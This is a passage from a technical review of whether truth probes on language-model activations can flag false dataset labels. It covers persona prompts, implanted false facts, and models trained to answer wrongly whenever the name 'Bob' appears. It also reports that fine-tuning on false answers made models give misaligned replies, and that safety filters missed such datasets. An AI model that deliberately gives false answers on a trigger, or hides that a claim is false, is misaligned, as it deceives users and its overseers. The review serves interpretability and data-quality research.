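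A prompt alone made Llama identify itself as the character every time. For all 15 characters, the probe's scores for falsehoods the character would have accepted rose relative to its scores for the other falsehoods. But the two sets of scores stayed close, and the scores for the accepted falsehoods didn't reach those for true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that a prompt changes what the model says much more than what it represents as true.

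Ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers had a similarly small effect. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, it raised the score of falsehoods from the character's era by 0.05, to 0.43. When challenged, the model stood by them only 14% of the time. A more thorough method, which trains the model to prefer in-character answers and then to describe itself as the character, had a larger effect. In Llama, it raised the score of the era's falsehoods by 0.20 relative to matched falsehoods, while ordinary fine-tuning left the difference close to zero. The model defended the era's falsehoods 62% of the time. So a character may begin to affect the truth direction when training builds it deeply into the model.

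Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that their probe may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief. Beliefs of a past era tend to be plausible falsehoods, unlike the blunt ones in the probe's training set. The probe also learned from plain text, while the test statements came in a chat format. In Llama, it ranked true chat-formatted statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but it was at chance between layers 24 and 30. One of their more striking findings is that a character prompt lowers the scores of every kind of statement, including undisputed truths. That finding is weaker because its figures come from layer 30.

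The two studies differ in too many ways to say why one found a reversal and the other a small shift. Lampinen and colleagues used conversations in which the model had apparently argued for the false claims itself, and they scored its answers to questions. Sturgeon and colleagues described a character in a prompt and scored separate statements in the user's part of the chat. They got similar results when the statements were in the model's part, so position alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Whether the model has already asserted the claims may matter more, but nobody has varied that factor by itself.

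### True and false answers under the same character

A character prompt can also make a probe look better than it is. If all the false answers come from a conspiracy theorist and all the true ones from a helpful assistant, a probe can separate them by recognizing the conspiracy theorist. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed this shortcut in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They had three models answer questions as 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and again as an ordinary assistant. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt and tested whether probes still ranked the true one higher.

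They also tested private belief, using a prompt that described someone who believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so. A probe that tracks the character's belief should give 13 a higher truth score than 42. The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Private belief test |
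|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Statements in chat format, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Two probes that scored well in the first column ranked true answers below false ones when both followed the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that such probes had learned to recognize likely text or obedience to instructions. When a prompt tells the model to play a flat-earther, the true answer is less likely than the false one and disobeys the instruction. The "Did you lie?" probe easily passed the private belief test but still scored 0.33, so a probe can fail here even if it doesn't follow the character's belief.

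The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training set includes questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, which separates truth from both obedience and likelihood. Its AUROC stayed at or above 0.9 in all three models, the best evidence so far that a probe can track the facts while the model plays a character. However, the questions covered only facts that the models state correctly as ordinary assistants, and each test was a single exchange. Nobody has tested the probe on a long conversation, and the conversation study's probe gave reversed readings even though it had also learned from examples with instructions to answer wrongly.

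### Datasets written in someone's voice

A dataset can supply a character without anyone intending it. Questions and answers from an astrology forum carry the forum's vocabulary and assumptions. The style of a scanned medical textbook from 1850 shows on every page what kind of author wrote it. If the developer runs these texts through the model unchanged, the probe may score each label by the standards of the forum or the textbook.

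This could make the probe miss false labels and flag correct ones. Suppose the textbook collection contains the question "What causes cholera?" with the label "bad air", a common view when the textbooks were written. The probe may give this label a high score because it fits the textbook's voice. If a later editor has corrected the label to "a bacterium", the probe may flag the correction because it doesn't fit that voice.

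None of the studies scored a mislabelled dataset with a distinctive voice, so these conclusions are inferences from experiments with prompts and conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues found small shifts, and the science-fiction stories had a weak effect, so the risk is probably lower for a single page of an old textbook than for a long dialogue in which the model has been answering as its author.

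The developer also has to decide what the label is supposed to record. If the dataset documents what physicians thought in 1850, "bad air" is correct. Rewriting the question as "What did most physicians in 1850 think caused cholera?" makes the label match both the author's belief and the facts, so it no longer matters which of the two the probe reads.

### Framing checks

A developer can look for the influence of a voice by scoring each label several times with different text in front of it:

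1. Write the label and a contrary answer as two plain claims, in the format of the probe's training texts and without the dataset's introduction.
2. Score both claims as they stand, then after an introduction in the dataset's own voice, and then after one in an opposed voice, such as a modern physician's for the 1850 textbook.
3. For each framing, subtract the contrary claim's score from the label's. A negative difference is a flag.
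4. Repeat this with an unrelated introduction of similar length.

The subtraction in step 3 matters because a new introduction can raise or lower every score at once. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the chat format shifts the probe's scale, so they report differences instead of raw scores. Schouten and colleagues' results support step 4. If an introduction about gardening moves a label's score as much as the modern physician's introduction does, the developer can't attribute the change to the physician's beliefs.

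The simplest way to use the results is to keep only the flags that appear in every framing. The example below shows how that might work, using invented differences for three claims that a dataset marks as true.

| Claim | No introduction | Physician in 1850 | Modern physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liver pumps blood around the body. | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| Bad air causes cholera. | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| A bacterium causes cholera. | 3 | −1 | 4 |

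The rule keeps the flag on the liver claim, which physicians in both periods would reject. It rightly ignores the flag that the bacterium claim gets in the 1850 voice, but it also drops the flag on "bad air", the kind of error an 1850 textbook is most likely to contain. A developer who wants to find such errors should keep the unstable flags in a separate group rather than discard them. Requiring agreement across many framings also loses sound flags by chance. If each framing has an independent one-in-ten chance of reversing a sound flag, only about two-thirds of the sound flags will survive four framings.

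Several experiments support the reason for these checks by showing that framing changes a probe's scores. The rule itself has less support, because none of the experiments measured whether stable flags are right more often than unstable ones. A stable flag could still be wrong, for example where a correct label contradicts a popular myth.

There is stronger evidence for testing the probe before using it. The developer takes questions with known answers, pairs each with a true and a false answer, places them after the dataset's own introduction, and measures the probe's AUROC. Von Klinski and colleagues' comparison shows that this test can reveal problems in a probe that seemed reliable. The questions must be about the dataset's subject, because in the conversation study the probe gave normal readings on general science questions but reversed readings on questions about the conversation's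 topic. A probe for the 1850 textbook therefore needs testing on medical questions, including some that physicians of the time got wrong.

Direct evidence also supports adding questions that the model is told to answer wrongly to the probe's training set, at least for single prompts. One could also present the dataset's text as a quotation from a named source, so that the model isn't in the role of its author. The weak effect of the stories suggests that this might help, but nobody has compared quoted and unquoted versions of the same labels.

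## Does a model still represent a label as false after being trained on it?

A prompt can reverse a probe's reading, but the reading can recover when the prompt changes. Training on a label changes the model's parameters, so its effect carries over to every later prompt.

Suppose a dataset names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a developer trains a model on it until the model answers "Sydney". Training may have changed only how the model turns its internal state into an answer. The middle layers would then still represent Canberra as the capital, and a probe on them would give the label a low score and flag it. But training may also have changed what those layers represent, in which case the label would score high and pass, even though the same check before training would have caught it.

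Training can also shift the model's activations so that the old truth direction no longer separates true statements from false ones. The probe's score is then not evidence about the label. A developer can test for this by measuring the probe's AUROC on undisputed statements before and after training.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for "Bob"

Mallen and colleagues trained eight language models to make mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared. Bob's mistakes followed a different rule in each of twelve datasets. In the addition dataset, the rule added one to the first digit of the true total, so Bob accepted 25 + 13 = 48.

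The researchers then fitted probes to the trained models' activations, using only Alice's prompts, where the model's output and the truth coincide. They applied these probes to Bob's prompts, where the two differ. A probe that had learned to predict the output would give Bob's answers. They measured success as

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Each AUROC is measured against the truth. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained to predict the correct answers from Alice's prompts.

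The best probe, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe in that test averaged an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and so recovered 75% of the gap (calculated from unrounded figures). The models therefore still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. Training had removed almost none of the information, since a probe fitted to correct labels on Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.87 on Alice's.

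Probes on later layers were less reliable because they sometimes tracked the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose AUROC on Alice's prompts was at least 95% as far above chance (0.50) as the best layer's. For example, if the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, they would choose the earliest layer with an AUROC of at least 0.88.

The training method had a smaller effect. Most of the models were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. On the harder test, the best probe recovered 76% of the gap in these models and 69% in models with all their parameters trained. CCS recovered 54% when fitted to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's. A developer who runs CCS on a trained model should therefore be wary of fitting it to the suspect dataset.

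These models are a favourable case for probing because Alice's half of the training rewarded them for keeping the correct answer available, and the name in the prompt indicated when to use it. A mislabelled dataset contains no second copy of the Sydney question with the correct answer. Its correct labels on other questions may help preserve the model's general ability to tell true from false, but they don't reward it for retaining Canberra as the answer to this one.

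### Facts implanted on purpose

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a model accept a falsehood completely. They implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods:

- **Prompting.** They wrote 20 persuasive prompts for a fact and used the most effective one.
- **Editing.** They used an algorithm that changes selected parameters to replace one association with another, such as the temperature for baking a cake.
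- **Synthetic documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 generated texts, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then fitted an ordinary truth probe to the altered model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. An implanted fact counted as accepted if the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. Both prompting and synthetic documents usually produced this reversal, except for the most obvious falsehoods. A developer who ran such a probe after training would therefore miss many of the false claims the model had learned.

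Models that had learned the falsehood from documents usually defended it when another model argued against it, while prompted models often gave it up. Prompting changes no parameters, so the prompted models must still have had the original knowledge, yet the ordinary probe scored the false claim as true. A high score for a false claim is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the true answer.

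Slocum and colleagues also looked for any remaining difference between implanted falsehoods and the truth. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained an adversarial probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, then repeated this for each fact. The probe is adversarial because it is trained on implanted falsehoods marked as false, so it can use any direction that distinguishes them. The implanted true facts keep it from relying only on whether material was recently trained.

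| Kind of falsehood | Example | Result for facts implanted with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The probe missed all of them |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The probe caught them |
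| Glaring error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The probe caught them |

The probe's successes don't prove that the model disbelieved the facts, because the probe may have detected a trace of the training documents instead. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and that the probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed.

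A developer could build a similar probe from label errors that reviewers have already confirmed. It would probably do worst on plausible mistakes, which annotators are also most likely to make. But 40,000 documents about one fact is far more training than a typical label gets, so a wrong answer that appears once should change the representation much less, though mistakes that follow a common pattern reinforce one another.

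### Training on answers of graded wrongness

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) varied how wrong the training answers were. They had a model write incorrect answers to questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite each answer three times to make it worse. Another model rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. For example, the answer to where to see the Eiffel Tower might be Madrid at the lowest level, London at the middle level and the Gulf of Mexico at the highest. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on one level at a time.

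Before training, the model's internal readings and its choices agreed. A truthfulness probe separated the correct answer from a wrong one more easily when the wrong one was worse, and so did the probabilities that the model assigned in a multiple-choice question. After training, three measures disagreed:

- When the model wrote its own answers to new questions, they were about as wrong as the ones it had learned from.
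- When it had to choose from a list, it still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.
- The probe became worse at separating the correct answer from wrong answers of the trained level, and the decline was greater at higher levels.

After training, one kind of output preserved the truth better than the probe did, although one might expect the activations to preserve it better than the outputs. The probe also lost most of its ability to detect the labels that were most wrong, which had been the easiest to detect before training. Either the representation had changed, or the probe no longer suited the trained model's activations. In both cases, a developer who waited until after training to use the probe would have missed false labels that it could have flagged earlier. However, every answer in these datasets was wrong, so the effect should be weaker in a dataset with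 only a few errors.

### Single facts and surviving belief

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained the model on one changed fact at a time, such as a version of history in which Britain voted to stay in the European Union. They used 12 facts for which the original model clearly preferred the true version. After training, they measured how far the truth still outranked the falsehood:

surviving belief = (mean probe score of true statements − mean probe score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

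If the probe's scores average 2 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the surviving belief is (2 − (−1)) / 1.5 = 2. If training changes the averages to 0.5 and 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same, the surviving belief falls to −0.2, and the probe now scores the false statements higher on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the figures comparable between models whose scores have different spreads.

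Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked whether a conflict between what a model states and what it represents has side effects. Earlier work had found that training a model on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their study found a similar effect from training on false answers with no harmful content. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of answers to unrelated questions that an automated judge classified as misaligned rose from 4% at the lowest level of wrongness to over 60% at the highest.

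Among models trained on a single false fact, those that retained more belief in the truth gave more misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The model trained on a falsehood about Pluto gave more misaligned answers than expected from its remaining belief in the truth, and the 0.96 appears to exclude it.

A correlation across 12 facts does not prove that the conflict causes the misalignment. With so few facts, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.35 to 0.93. The facts also differ in other ways. For example, a falsehood that contradicts basic knowledge may be hard to implant, so more of the model's original belief survives. It may also resemble deliberate lying, which could cause the misalignment independently of the conflict.

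One experiment reduces this problem by holding the fact constant and changing how the researchers generated the training answers. In the instructed version, they told the model to give wrong answers based on the false claim and never admit that the claim was false. In the immersive version, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers. Training on the immersive answers led to less misalignment than training on the instructed ones for 11 of the 12 facts. Most models trained on the immersive answers also had a surviving belief below zero, meaning the probe ranked the falsehood above the truth.

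This fits the idea that a conflict causes the misalignment. But at the same level of surviving belief, models trained on the immersive answers were still less misaligned, so surviving belief can't be the whole explanation. A stronger test would keep the training text the same and change the belief directly, for example by moving the activations along the truth direction.

Annotators who make an honest mistake usually write as if they were right, so their text is probably closer to the immersive framing. After a model is trained on such text, a probe would tend to classify the false label as true. The false labels that a probe still catches after training may be the ones that conflict most obviously with the rest of what the model has learned.

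### Could a filter catch these datasets first?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether ordinary screening would have given any warning. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any single-fact dataset they screened. GPT-4o, asked to score the answers for harm, flagged at most about 1%. Both flagged at least three-quarters of the answers in datasets of dangerous medical and financial advice, so they could detect openly harmful material, but a false claim about a referendum is not openly harmful.

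The researchers also trained a simple classifier on word counts to tell instructed answers from immersive ones. It was 89% accurate when its training data included other answers about the same facts but only 60% accurate on a fact absent from that data, which suggests it had learned wording specific to each fact. Persona vectors, which measure traits such as dishonesty in the model's activations, responded to the falsehoods but gave similar readings for both framings.

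Filters that look for harm are therefore a poor substitute for checking whether labels are true. The researchers didn't test a truth probe as a filter for whole datasets, but they used one on the untrained model to choose which facts to study. It separated the candidates cleanly, with an AUROC of either at least 0.75 or at most 0.4 on each. The low-scoring facts were all about events after the model's training data ended.

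### A falsity reading that disappears

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, examined trained models with a Jacobian lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the words they would tend to produce at the output. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Unlike a truth probe, the lens is not trained on statements marked true or false.

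They used Qwen3-8B and models they had trained on synthetic documents, each about one false fact. They put a fact in the prompt and took the reading just after it, averaged over the middle layers.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
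| Trained on one false fact | A false fact used to train another model | 0.324 |

Training a model on a falsehood reduced the lens reading for that falsehood to the level of a true statement. The reading for other falsehoods also fell, but only by about 40%, so most of the effect was specific to the trained fact. The researchers had fitted the lens to the original model, so it might no longer have worked on the trained ones, but new lenses fitted to the trained models gave the same results.

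The study also trained a model on documents about many false facts. Before each document, a marked slot in the prompt stated the fact. When new facts were put in the slot, the model's falsity reading was near zero for both false facts (0.013) and true ones (0.010). It had apparently learned to treat anything in the slot as true. If a dataset's false labels all follow the same distinctive header, a model trained on them might likewise treat everything under that header as true, including labels left out of training. Mallen and colleagues' models also had a marker, the name "Bob", but probes could still recover the truth when it was present. The two studies used different training texts and instruments, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

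A missing falsity reading is limited evidence that the model believes a claim, because the model may represent the claim as false without being about to produce a word like "wrong". Sutradhar and Roger compared the reading with whether the model gave up a fact after being told twice that the fact was mistaken. In the model trained on many facts, the two had almost no correlation. After further training that rewarded the model for using facts without mentioning the slot, the correlation was moderate, and the model more often gave up facts with higher readings.

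### How errors enter during training

In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues trained large models on labels from much smaller ones. The large models often became more accurate at first, then less accurate as they learned the small models' mistakes. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, accuracy began to fall well before the models had gone through the data once. Stopping at the point of highest accuracy would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels, and about 15 points more on language tasks. The researchers could identify that point only because they had the correct answers.

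The kind of error made a large difference. Burns and colleagues created sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns:

- When the errors were random, the models often kept improving throughout training, because there was no rule behind the errors to learn.
- When the errors fell on the longest questions, the models learned them much faster than they learned a small model's natural mistakes.
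- When the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, the models simply copied it and recovered almost none of the gap.

Larger models generally copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human mistakes, since models learn from human writing and may be very good at predicting what people will get wrong. The experiments suggest that isolated mistakes are less likely to change a model than a misconception that many annotators share. The models were from 2023, so the timing may differ in current ones.

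Another result from the same study complicates the case for probing before training. Burns and colleagues found that training a model on weak labels, some of which were wrong, made the right answers easier for a linear probe to find. A probe fitted to correct labels on the model's last layer was 72% accurate on average before this training and 78% accurate after it.

The improvement is plausible because most of the labels were right, so training taught the model which distinctions mattered for the task. But the researchers measured accuracy on new questions, not on the mislabelled questions used in training. A developer could try to get the same benefit by training a copy of the model on half the dataset and using it to check the other half. The copy would not have been trained on the labels it checks, but it could still learn a misconception that appears in both halves.

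### Which checkpoint to score

Scoring the labels with the base checkpoint is safest, because training on them can change what the model represents. The "Bob" experiments show that a probe can still detect false answers after training, but the later studies show that it can also stop detecting them. The developer can't know in advance which will happen with a particular label. None of these studies scored an ordinary mislabelled dataset both before and after training, so this recommendation is based on experiments with planted errors.

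If a developer no longer has the base checkpoint, an early checkpoint is probably better than the final one, since models tend to learn a supervisor's mistakes late in training. With LoRA, the developer can recover the base model by switching off the adapter, unless someone has merged it into the original weights. If the dataset has been public for years, the base model's pretraining data may also have included its false labels.

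A developer who keeps the checkpoints from before and after training can run another test. For each label, the developer subtracts a contrary claim's score from the label's score, as in the framing checks, once with each checkpoint.

| Difference before | Difference after | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | The model still represents the label as false, whatever it now answers |
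| Negative | Positive | Training changed the representation in the label's favour |
| Positive | Positive | The model agreed with the label from the start |
| Positive | Negative | Other training data contradicted the label, or the probe no longer works |

Training can shift all the scores, so the developer should measure the same change for false claims that the dataset doesn't mention. If a label's difference rises from −3 to 1 and the difference for those claims rises by 0.5 on average, about 3.5 points of the change are specific to the label. The change could also appear because the original probe no longer works well on the trained model. Fitting a second probe to the trained model, as Sutradhar and Roger did with their lens, helps to rule this out. The developer should fit it to verified statements from outside the dataset.

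A change from negative to positive does not show that the label is false, because a correct label that names a newly elected mayor may produce the same change. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that a model cannot distinguish a genuine update that contradicts its earlier knowledge from a falsehood. The comparison is more useful after a reviewer has identified the wrong labels, because it can then help show which of them the model has come to represent as true.

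## Does a probe catch label errors that asking the model would miss?

A developer can check a label by asking the model, which doesn't require recording activations as a truth probe does. The probe is worth the extra work only if it finds false labels that simpler checks miss. No published study appears to have run a truth probe on a real question-and-answer dataset and had experts check the labels it flagged, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that the model's output probabilities contain most of the information a probe can read, provided the developer corrects the threshold.

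### What a probe has to beat

The simplest rival is the model's stated answer. The developer asks "Can penguins fly?" and flags the label if the model answers differently.

The developer can also use the scores behind that answer. Before choosing a word, a model gives every candidate a raw score called a logit, which it then converts to a probability. The yes–no margin is the difference between two of these scores:

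m = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

The model answers "Yes" when the margin is above zero. But many models are biased towards one answer regardless of the question, so zero may be the wrong threshold. In this invented example, every margin is positive.

| Question | Dataset's label | Margin | Flag at threshold 0? | Flag at threshold 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 7 | no | no |
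| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 6 | no | no |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | 3 | no | yes |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No | 2 | yes | no |

At a threshold of 0, the check passes the only false label and flags a correct one. At 4.5, the median margin, it gets all four labels right. The median is a sensible threshold when "yes" is the right answer to half the questions. If the share of "yes" answers is different, the developer can estimate it from the dataset's labels, as long as most of them are right.

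Another option is to have several models vote, which helps when they make different mistakes. Older methods also exist, which train a classifier on the dataset and flag the labels it fits worst, because a wrong label often breaks the pattern the other labels follow.

### Right answers behind a bad threshold

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared a probe with the model's outputs on the same questions. Each model received a list of premises and a conclusion, and was asked whether the conclusion followed. The 600 problems came from 30 logical structures, each written for 20 topics. Each problem appeared once with a valid conclusion and once with that conclusion made invalid by a single edit, such as adding "not".

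Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A logistic regression probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964, although it was always tested on a logical structure absent from its training set. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.887, so it achieved more than four-fifths of the probe's improvement over guessing (0.5).

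The stated answers were no better than chance because the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each structure. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid, not which ones. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the average margin to zero.

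The probe was still more accurate in this model, at 89.8%. Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering closed that gap too, raising its accuracy to 90.2%. In larger models, the probe added little.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of stated answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of margin with corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
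| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's stated answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no", and the researchers counted these as wrong. Using the margin avoids this problem.

The right threshold depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, wording and answer words, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, while the AUROC of the margin varied much less. A threshold fitted to one wording carried over only partly to others, so a developer should reset it for each new prompt.

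### Was the probe detecting validity?

Some of the probe's success came from the wording of the conclusions. When the researchers removed the premises, which makes it impossible to judge whether a conclusion follows, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Adding "not" to a sensible sentence often makes it implausible, and a probe can detect that without any logic. On edits that swapped the roles of two things without changing the words, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the probe must have been using the premises in those cases.

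The researchers also had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict which were correct. A baseline that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, matched or beat the probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, so anyone could spot many of the errors without looking at activations. Someone checking labels should run a similar baseline, because careless annotators may also write differently from careful ones.

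### Where the probe still helps

In the 4B and 8B models, the probe's lead over the margin was only about 0.01 AUROC, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. But even a probe with a small average lead can disagree with the model in useful ways. The 4B model answered 82 questions wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). The probe was 95.0% accurate overall, so it made about 60 errors, 30 on questions the model also got wrong and about 30 on questions the model got right. The probe was therefore right in about 63% of its disagreements with the model's stated answer (52 of about 82). A reviewer would find some extra errors by checking those disagreements, but shouldn't simply accept the probe's verdict.

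The probe had a larger advantage on a task that the model could only partly do. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other routes, so the position alone did not show whether the answer was yes or no. On routes of two or three moves, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704. On longer routes, both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581. A probe may therefore help most on questions at the edge of the model's ability, where its verdicts are also least reliable.

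Correcting the threshold also fails if the model mixes up the answer symbols. When the 4B model had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" otherwise, its margin had an AUROC as low as 0.03, which means it ranked the examples in almost exactly the wrong order. Using "yes" and "no" avoids this.

These experiments used synthetic English problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues did not test natural datasets with noisy labels, or models whose training had rewarded false answers. Moving a threshold would not help with Mallen and colleagues' "Bob" models, because the margins would favour Bob's wrong answers. The probe's advantage on those models matters less to a developer who has the base checkpoint.

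### Rereading the earlier evidence

A corrected threshold also explains much of the original gain from contrast-consistent search (CCS). In Burns and colleagues' 2022 experiments, CCS was 8.4 percentage points more accurate than the model's uncorrected stated answers. Calibration alone raised the accuracy of those answers from 62.8% to 67.2%, just over half of that gain. CCS makes a similar correction by subtracting the mean.

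Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked why probes and outputs disagree. They trained probes on correct answers to three sets of questions and compared them with the output probabilities of two older models. They also took a weighted average of the two:

p_combined = λ p_probe + (1 − λ) p_output

They chose the weight λ using 500 separate questions from each dataset. The table gives the accuracies for GPT-J, the larger model.

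| Questions | Outputs | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were rare, except on CREAK. More often, when the two disagreed, one of them was uncertain. The probes were also better calibrated than the outputs. Combining the two helped in four of six cases because each did better on some questions. The CREAK result is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge than it seems, since an accuracy near 50% could come from a shifted threshold. Liu, Casper and colleagues also suspected that a better prompt would change the result.

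Their probes also had an unfair advantage, because the probes were trained on many correct answers while the model was given none. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model, GPT-2 XL, on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. A developer with enough verified answers to train a probe should therefore also try fine-tuning a copy of the model on them.

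In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found a larger advantage for probes. They had models answer questions freely and tested several ways of detecting wrong answers. Their probe used the activations at the words containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In a version of Mistral 7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia, compared with 0.75 for the output scores on the same words and 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. On maths, the figures were 0.92, 0.71 and 0.60. In Llama 3 8B, the probe's lead over the output scores on trivia was only 0.04.

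The researchers had trained these probes on right and wrong answers to the same kind of question they tested them on. When they trained a probe on one task and used it on another, it rarely beat the output scores. Probes did transfer somewhat between tasks that required similar skills, such as recalling facts. So a probe trained on easy, undisputed statements may not beat the output scores on harder questions.

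Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For some kinds of error, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, including on questions that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. So the activations contained information about the right answer that the usual output did not show. But the researchers compared the probe's choices only with the model's default answer, a random choice and a majority vote, not with choices based on the model's output scores for the same 30 answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain required a probe.

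A more recent comparison favours the model's outputs over probes. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models on 500 trivia questions. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the average probability the model gave to the words in its answer detected errors 0.02 to 0.10 AUROC better than a probe. The probes covered only the first five positions of each response, starting just before the answer, so they may have missed the words where Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal. Roy and colleagues think the probe's main advantage is that it can warn of an error before the model has written anything, but this doesn't help with checking labels, where the answer already exists.

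### Labelling a dataset from outputs alone

Output probabilities can also do the job of CCS, which is to find answers without any labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from the others:

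P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Suppose four labels follow a pattern that the model recognizes, such as whether a maths solution is correct, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9. Their score, the sum of the log probabilities, is 4 log 0.9, or about −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and each gets a probability of 0.5, the score is lower, at about −2.77.

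Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. I(D) discourages this by counting contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers usually started with 50. Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
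2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with CCS probes and with models fine-tuned on existing labels.

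| Task | CCS | ICM | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
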